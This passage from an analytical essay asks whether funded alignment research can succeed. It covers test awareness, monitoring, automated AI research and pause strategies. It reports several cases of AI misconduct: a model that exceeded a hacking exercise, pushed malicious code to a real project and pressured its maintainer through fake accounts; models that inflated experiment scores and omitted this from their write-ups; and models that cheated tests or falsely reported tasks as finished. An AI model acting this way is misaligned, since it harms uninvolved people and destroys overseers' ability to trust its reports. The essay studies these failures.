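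The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Their reasoning shows a problem with using the list as a roadmap, because the claim that models can't do much harm in secret gets weaker as models become more capable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though the results were consistent with a steady trend. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An argument about a superhuman system could not use this claim, so it would have to rely mostly on showing that the system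 has no hidden misalignment, and nobody has a list of tasks that would establish that.

### What would a larger budget buy?

Kutasov's experiments give a small example of a known relation between effort and results. Roughly tripling the training examples cut harmful choices from about 3% to about 1%. If the rate kept falling in inverse proportion to the number of examples, reducing it to one in a million would take 10,000 times as many examples, or around 850 billion tokens. A planner could at least test this extrapolation, though it is a bold one to make from two points.

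The same experiments suggest that design matters more than quantity. Using one twenty-eighth of the tokens, the advice examples worked as well as the direct training, and leaving out a single rewriting step removed nearly all the benefit. Money spent on more examples of the wrong kind would have achieved little. But when designs differ this much in effectiveness and trying one is cheap, it makes sense to pay many teams to look for better ones.

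Nobody knows of a similar relation for superhuman systems, so Gan's model of moving computing power into safety research had to assume one. AI developers, by contrast, have known for years roughly how much more data and computing power improve an AI model's general performance, which is one reason investors have paid for enormous data centers.

### Would all the routes fail together?

Alignment researchers are pursuing several routes. Some try to give a model good motives through training. Researchers who work on control, such as those at Redwood Research, assume that the motives may be bad and use monitoring and restrictions to limit the harm. Interpretability researchers try to read a model's motives from its internal activity, and others are looking for mathematical guarantees.

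These routes have different weaknesses, which is encouraging. Training can produce a model that behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched. Monitoring is meant to handle this case, but it fails if the model can fool its monitors. Interpretability might still work then if researchers know what to look for. A mathematical guarantee depends on how accurate its assumptions about real neural networks are.

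None of the routes looks reliable alone. Paul Christiano, who pioneered a standard method for training models with human feedback, gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Four independent routes with a 30% chance each would together have a 76% chance of success. If there were also an even chance that all four would fail for lack of the same idea, the figure would fall to 38%.

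A shared failure is quite plausible, because researchers develop and check nearly all of these methods on present models. If superhuman systems differ from present ones in an important way, several methods could stop working at once. The mathematical work is probably the least exposed to this risk, but it is the furthest from producing something a company could use.

### Can researchers trust their tests?

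Alignment researchers get results quickly. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used a simple form of training because it was fast and let them compare many sets of examples. HIV researchers, by contrast, had to wait years for each large trial. It is much harder for alignment researchers to know whether their results are correct than to get them.

Even a sound test can reveal little about rare failures. If a model passes all of 1,000 staged tests, its true failure rate on such tests could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Applying either limit to real use also assumes that the tests resemble the situations the model will meet there.

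Results from tests on present models may not hold for stronger ones. People can still check much of what present models do, so training can correct mistakes that it would miss in a more capable system. A model too weak to succeed at a harmful plan may have no reason to try one. New abilities or motives can also appear as models grow, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among the limitations of its argument. HIV researchers had a similar problem when a vaccine that protected two-thirds of macaques did not protect people.

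Another difficulty is that a model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has bad motives, and that such a model would misbehave in half of the tests it mistook for real situations. If the model never recognized a test, ten clean results would reduce the 20% to about 0.02%. But if it had a 90% chance of recognizing each test and behaved well whenever it did, ten clean results would only reduce the 20% to 13%.

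An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access enabled and the usual safeguards against hacking disabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

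The institute later replayed the scenario. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, although when asked separately it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the improvement. If two expert groups can't agree on whether a model has improved, the feedback is not reliable enough to guide a large program.

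Some researchers think the position is already hopeless, but experiments can still show how models would behave without human constraints. Højmark and colleagues changed their models' beliefs through training, partly because a model can recognize a preference stated in a prompt as a test, and so detected a motive that ordinary tests would have missed. Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity, and real incidents will keep supplying evidence, though some will cause serious harm. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, written by an OpenAI employee, therefore goes too far in claiming that models are becoming so aware of their situation that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about their unconstrained behavior.

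Still, the trend is in the wrong direction. When Højmark's group used prompts instead, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A model that reasons this way can pass a test for reward-seeking because it is seeking reward. In a March review of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, METR (2026) had warned that awareness of testing might weaken the company's assessment. Anthropic itself describes its automated tests as only proxies for misalignment in the real world.

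### What do the insiders think?

Funders are acting as if money would help, but researchers are more divided on the question. Coefficient Giving alone has committed more than $1 billion this year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's view that human extinction is the expected result if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. In a book published the same year, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that AI development is closer to alchemy than to a mature science, because developers grow AI systems without understanding how they think.

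Yudkowsky and Soares have not softened their position. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an essay marking the first anniversary of the book of the same name, describes AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's systems over the summer and hacked other companies.

MIRI acted on this belief in 2024, when it stopped most of its technical research, and it now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, a research group turning away from its own subject is strong evidence against readiness. But MIRI had concentrated on mathematical theories of ideal agents, which produced few methods applicable to language models. Its leaders may be generalizing from the failure of one approach.

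Evan Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work. In November 2025, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones (Hubinger 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). He recommended a chart by his colleague Chris Olah that ranks how hard AI safety might be. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP (an unsolved problem in mathematics), to impossible. Engineers improved the steam engine for decades before anyone had a good theory of heat, so the chart covers much the same range as the distinction between engineering and conceptual bottlenecks.

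Hubinger's latest statement is bleaker. According to the journalist Ali (2026), he said in September 2026 that Anthropic still had no plan for solving the problem and that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. His statement is more credible than most insiders' claims because he is a senior employee speaking against his company's commercial interest. But he has stayed in the job, so he evidently thinks research is worth doing without a complete plan.

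Jan Leike, who moved to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, is the best-known optimist. He argues for steady iteration, in which researchers find a failure, work out its cause, fix it and test the fix on situations left out of training. In January 2026 he wrote that alignment was not solved but looked increasingly solvable. He also co-wrote Kutasov's study, published in May, which describes aligning superintelligent AI as an unsolved problem. He hopes present methods can make AI systems trustworthy enough to help with the rest of the problem, so those methods wouldn't need to work on superintelligence directly.

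Leike and Soares agree that nobody can align a superintelligence today. They disagree about whether stronger models will first fail in ways that people can notice and survive. If they do, researchers can keep correcting them, as NASA's engineers did with the F-1 rocket engine. Iteration will not work if the first serious failure goes unnoticed until it is too late to correct.

### An engineering problem now, a conceptual one later?

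Hubinger's remarks suggest that aligning present systems is an engineering problem but aligning superhuman ones is not. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar split in opinion about the company. If Anthropic's approach can handle the problems, what remains is mostly a matter of executing well, which looks achievable. If the problems go well beyond what it can handle, the outlook is grim for everyone.

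The table below scores the two problems separately, in the same way as the historical programs.

| Sign | Present systems | Superhuman systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreed test | Partly | No |
| 2. Working core | Partly | No |
| 3. Sufficient sub-problems | Partly | No |
| 4. Spending and results | Partly | No |
| 5. Independent routes | Yes | Partly |
| 6. Fast, trustworthy feedback | Partly | No |
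| 7. Insiders | Yes | Partly |

The scores support the verdict on superhuman systems better than the verdict on present ones. A working core was the most informative sign in the historical cases. Alignment has one for present systems, but it is unproven in many situations beyond the tests where it works well. Companies also replace their models every few months, so the systems that researchers are trying to align keep changing.

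A reader could reasonably change several scores. Leike might give the core a "yes" for present systems and a "partly" for superhuman ones, because the methods have so far kept working with each increase in capability. Soares would probably give present systems a "no", because a model that behaves well for unknown reasons doesn't demonstrate the effect that matters.

The claim about present systems would be doubtful if misbehavior in unfamiliar situations stopped falling from one model to the next, despite plenty of money and effort. Outside testers could check this by writing new scenarios after each model finishes training. The Mythos 5 episode is evidence against the claim, because it came after Anthropic had adopted Kutasov's methods for its production models. Later models behaved better, which supports the claim unless they did so because they detected that they were being tested.

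Several results would weaken the claim that superhuman alignment needs a new idea. Before a company trains a stronger model, researchers could try to predict how often it will satisfy its grader at its users' expense. If these predictions held through several large increases in capability, researchers would have something like the calculations that let physicists trust a bomb they had never tested. Researchers could also run blind trials in which one team gives a strong model a hidden goal and other teams try to find it from the model's internal activity, even though the model has been told they are looking. Repeated success would give researchers feedback that doesn't depend on hiding the test from the model.

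A third result would be an improvement on OpenAI's 2023 experiment, in which GPT-4, trained by a weak supervisor, recovered only part of its full ability. If strong models trained by weak supervisors regularly did as well as models trained on correct answers, including on questions of honesty, human supervision might be enough for longer than pessimists expect.

No experiment on today's models can fully settle whether alignment research lacks a basic idea, since a superhuman system might still behave differently. Skeptics who think it does should still say in advance which results would change their minds. AI will probably not become superhuman at everything at once, and models already outdo most experts at some tasks, such as finding security flaws in software. The important boundary is between work that people can check, with whatever tools they have, and work that they can't. If "superhuman"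 always means the next model, no result could disprove the skeptics' claim, and the claim can't help a sponsor decide when to start a crash program.

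## Can AI researchers remove a conceptual bottleneck?

Every crash program from the atomic bomb to the COVID-19 vaccines relied on people for its ideas, and no sponsor could hire good researchers much faster than universities trained them. Automated alignment research, done mostly by AI systems, might escape that limit. A sponsor with enough computing power could start a thousand copies of an AI researcher in an afternoon. If the copies can produce new ideas as well as code, a sponsor could get more ideas by paying for more computing power, and even a small field could make good use of billions of dollars.

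AI researchers could also shorten work that has to be done in sequence, which adding more people can't do. Suppose a task takes eight years of sequential work, six for thinking and programming and two for running experiments. AI researchers who think and program ten times as fast would need 2.6 years. At a hundred times the speed, they would still need slightly more than two years, because the experiments would take as long as before.

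AI already seems to be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase. But models can improve faster without new concepts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that in June Anthropic described Claude as able to handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. That would help much more with an engineering bottleneck than with a conceptual one.

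### The proofs of November 2026

The best evidence that AI can supply missing ideas comes from mathematics. In November 2026, researchers using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, cites the proof to show how far AI has come since the chatbots of 2024.

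On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, described them that month in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The statement concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, too, they differ only in the determinant's minus signs. Those signs allow shortcuts that let a computer find the determinant of a large grid quickly. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to find the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size, so it has no comparable shortcut.

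These were real conceptual bottlenecks. Generations of mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody could have listed the tasks that would lead to a proof. So it is no longer reasonable to say AI can only do the engineering. The success rate is harder to judge, because failed attempts are rarely reported, and P versus NP, the more famous relative of VP ≠ VNP, is still open.

For both problems, however, mathematicians had agreed for decades on exactly what a proof would have to show, so AI only had to find the argument. Alignment researchers don't have a comparably exact definition of alignment for superhuman systems. The cryptographers at RESI hope to write one, and if they succeed, AI might find the proofs quickly. But someone would still have to judge whether the definition captured what people want from an aligned system, and a correct proof based on the wrong definition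 could be worse than no proof.

### Why proof checkers matter

Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions written for Lean, a proof-checking program. A Lean proof consists of very small steps, and the program accepts a step only if fixed logical rules allow it, regardless of the author's competence or honesty. People still have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem matches what they meant, but that is usually much quicker than reading the proof.

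Whether a sponsor can get good ideas by paying for many AI attempts depends on having a reliable way to check the results. Suppose an AI system finds a correct proof once in every thousand independent attempts. Five thousand attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one correct proof, and a reliable checker will identify it. Suppose instead that the only check is a human reviewer who accepts every correct proof but also 1% of the wrong ones. From the same five thousand attempts, the reviewer would accept about five correct proofs and fifty wrong ones. More attempts would produce more of both in the same proportion, so most of the accepted proofs would still be wrong.

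### Two tests in AI research

Research on AI lies between these extremes. Experiments can show whether a method works, but somebody has to choose good experiments and report them honestly.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI systems had to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had not seen that work, each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

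Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score, and their transcripts show they knew this would be misleading. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs of a useless method will score almost 1.9 points too high on average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up.

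Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the human paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method without crediting it, but neither model fully solved the task. Even when given the paper, Fable 5 did not match the original result. So the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as if for a leading conference.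 They rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents did all of the engineering. They fixed faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' early approaches.

The agents responded poorly when those ideas failed. They gave up their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, on the basis of small experiments, and never started over. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One agent concluded that the detector it had failed to build could not exist, which the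 expert reviewer called a "'proof by example' fallacy".

This bears directly on conceptual bottlenecks, because a field has one only after the obvious ideas have failed. The evidence is thin, though. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, the reviewers knew AI had written the answers, and some of the study's leaders are publicly skeptical that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but all these models are older than the November proofs. The AI may also have received a different kind of feedback in the tests than it did on the proofs. An agent can respond to a reviewer by adding a caveat, but adding one won't make Lean accept a proof with a gap.

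Agents already do well at alignment work that has a numerical score. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others (2026) in which agents worked on how to train a strong model with a weaker one as its supervisor, a problem OpenAI studied in 2023. The agents outperformed human researchers in a limited comparison.

### Which alignment research can people check?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that the first goal should be AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building such an AI should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and is probably much easier. Carlsmith also expects that any AI capable of escaping human control could do research at this level. If so, this help should be available for at least a short period before an AI escapes.

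Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The table combines this classification with the evidence from AI agents.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment | What AI agents have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A measurement improves | Training a strong model with a weak supervisor | Outperformed people in a limited comparison |
| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out why extra training reduces blackmail | Did the engineering, but experts rejected both papers |
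| "Conceptual research" | Thinking and arguing | Deciding whether the evidence shows that a stronger model is safe | No reliable test |

Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" in a narrow sense. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't belong in the last row, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't belong there either, because mathematicians could check it. AI may therefore be able to remove a conceptual bottleneck when people can recognize the right idea once they see it. This is harder when people can rely only on argument, and they have a poor record of settling such questions.

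Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to develop better ways of judging the rest. For example, developers could train a model without recent results in string theory, a branch of theoretical physics. Physicists who don't know string theory would then try to recover those results with the model's help, perhaps by listening to two copies debate. The experimenters would know the right answers, so they could measure which methods let people judge work beyond their own expertise. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether the same methods helped people find them.

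The main uncertainty is whether a method that works for string theory would work for alignment. Carlsmith admits that a large team of untrained people probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, however cleverly someone divided the job. But the first aim is to judge work at the level of the best human experts, which is much easier than judging the work of a superintelligence.

A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objects that research on making AI more capable may always be easier to automate. Companies can measure its success objectively, ultimately by revenue, and can try again after a failure. Alignment depends on fallible human judgment and may allow no second attempt. Carlsmith accepts much of this, but points out that misleading results slow down the companies' other research too, so they have a strong reason to fix the problem. Epoch's experiment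 supports both points. The models' inflated reports made extra work for the researchers, who had to check everything, but they could find the truth by looking at the scores.

### How honest AI researchers could mislead people

An AI system that secretly pursues its own aims could sabotage alignment research or hold back its best work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the research could mislead people even if the AI had no such aims. They consider a chain in which each generation of AI helps decide whether the next is safe, and everyone involved could sincerely reach the wrong conclusion.

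They give several reasons why mistakes by AI could be harder to find than mistakes by people. Developers train AI systems on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. An AI system can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving away the purpose of a secret test by naming the file "scheming_test.py". It can produce more work than anyone has time to read, and some of its arguments may be too hard for people to follow. In the example of the reviewer who accepts 1% of wrong proofs, training on that reviewer's approval would tend to raise that share.

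The models of early 2026 already gave grounds for concern. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and 29% of GPT-5.5's samples falsely stated that the task was finished.

Sound studies can still lead to a false conclusion if they share a mistaken assumption. Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of scheming, and ten studies test it. Each study would always clear an honest model and would clear a scheming one half the time. If all ten clear the model and their errors are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to 0.04%. But if there is a 10% chance that the studies share an assumption that would make them clear any model, the chance of scheming is about 4%, a hundred times higher. Another thousand studies of the same kind would hardly change it. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to share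 such an assumption, because they have the same training and probably the same blind spots.

Scientists normally find mistakes of this kind when later work fails. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light traveled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this process, because the experiment that exposes the mistake may be the release of a dangerous AI system. Leike and Soares disagree with each other about whether stronger systems will give earlier, survivable warnings. Without such warnings, faster AI researchers would only make the unnoticed error sooner.

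### Spending a head start at the last moment

If AI researchers keep improving, the best time for a crash program on alignment may be just before AI becomes too dangerous to control. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a plan of this kind in the October 2026 essay *Against SURA*. Alexander uses SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to mean the view that a company worried about AI should stop building it even if its rivals carry on.

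Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander thinks this probably won't happen, so people should also prepare for Plan C. In Buterin's summary of Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superhuman, they agree to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies catch up.

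The timing has an advantage. Suppose the useful output of AI researchers doubles every four months. A year from now, they would produce eight times as much in a month as they do today, and a three-month head start at that point would produce as much as two years of work at today's rate. Ord's argument for leaving specific research until late supports the same conclusion. But the calculation measures only how much the AI produces, and people may be least able to check the work when the AI is strongest.

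Buterin objects on moral grounds. Alexander used to recommend "asymmetric weapons" such as logical argument, which work better for people who are right, whereas racing ahead works equally well for anyone. Every company can tell itself that it is the responsible one and should get there first. Buterin thinks this differs little in practice from an openly nationalist race to dominate AI. The objection is also practical, because companies that all race for this reason may end up with no lead to use.

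Alexander answered that his first choice is also a pause by everyone and his second is a pause among the careful companies, though he accepted that the companies might fail to agree on one. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces this part of the reply. Alexander seems right that late AI labor could be extremely valuable, but that doesn't by itself justify racing, because a general pause at the same point would give the same AI researchers more time.

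The size of the lead matters a great deal. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic is in effect following a plan like this, and expects its lead to be less than a month. On the assumptions above, a month of work done a year from now would equal eight months at today's rate. That might be enough to finish a well-prepared list of experiments, but it is very little time to find a new idea and make sure it is right.

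Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution and co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, prefers a different kind of pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving suggests that a company unilaterally stop training more capable models and move the staff to alignment and product work. It would resume training if its rivals did not follow. The pause would use up some of the company's lead, but it could also serve as a rehearsal, showing how much alignment research its people and AI systems can do when the company concentrates on it.

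Paul Christiano thinks no single current approach is likely to be enough, and he also expects to depend on AI for the answer. In the November interview with Patel, he said that better grading and fixes for cheating should help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He describes this as dangerous, and he wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

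### What a late crash program would need beforehand

A company that plans to act at the last moment has to recognize when that moment has come. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update on METR's tests, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A company can know even less about its rivals' unreleased models. It would therefore need to decide in advance what would trigger action and leave a margin for error, giving up some of the benefit of waiting.

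It would also need tested methods for judging AI's work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. They also propose giving agents the notes and code from a finished research project that is too recent for their training data, to see whether they can continue it well. Both exercises are possible now, cost very little compared with a crash program, and would give a sponsor something close to a pilot, with results people could check.

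The first AI researcher in the chain has to be trustworthy, since it helps to judge all the others. If each generation has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the next, and these errors are independent, the chance that ten clearances in a row are correct is only about 60%. Control methods could reduce the damage from a mistake early in the chain, while people can still understand what the models are doing.

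Someone must also decide what the AI researchers should work on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open question which "ready-to-go research" a government project should give to AI once AI can do it. The easiest problems to hand over are those whose answers can be checked with a proof checker, a trustworthy score or a decisive experiment. Turning more of alignment into such problems is slow, partly conceptual work, so it should start well before the deadline. Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent research for AI to learn from and few experts who could grade its attempts.

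The computing power also has to be available. The Superalignment team struggled to get what OpenAI had promised it, and a company in the last weeks of a race would be under far more pressure to use its chips for something else. A reserve of chips that outsiders could inspect would be more credible than a promise. Security matters too, because a rival that steals the leading model takes away the lead that was supposed to provide time for the research.

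Finally, the program needs a way to fail safely. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI and favor an international halt, ask how a project could notice that its strategy had become too dangerous. If the AI researchers report that they found no solution, or if people can't tell whether a solution is right, a company needs some way to keep waiting without losing the race to its rivals. In an open letter, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and were not asking for a slowdown now.
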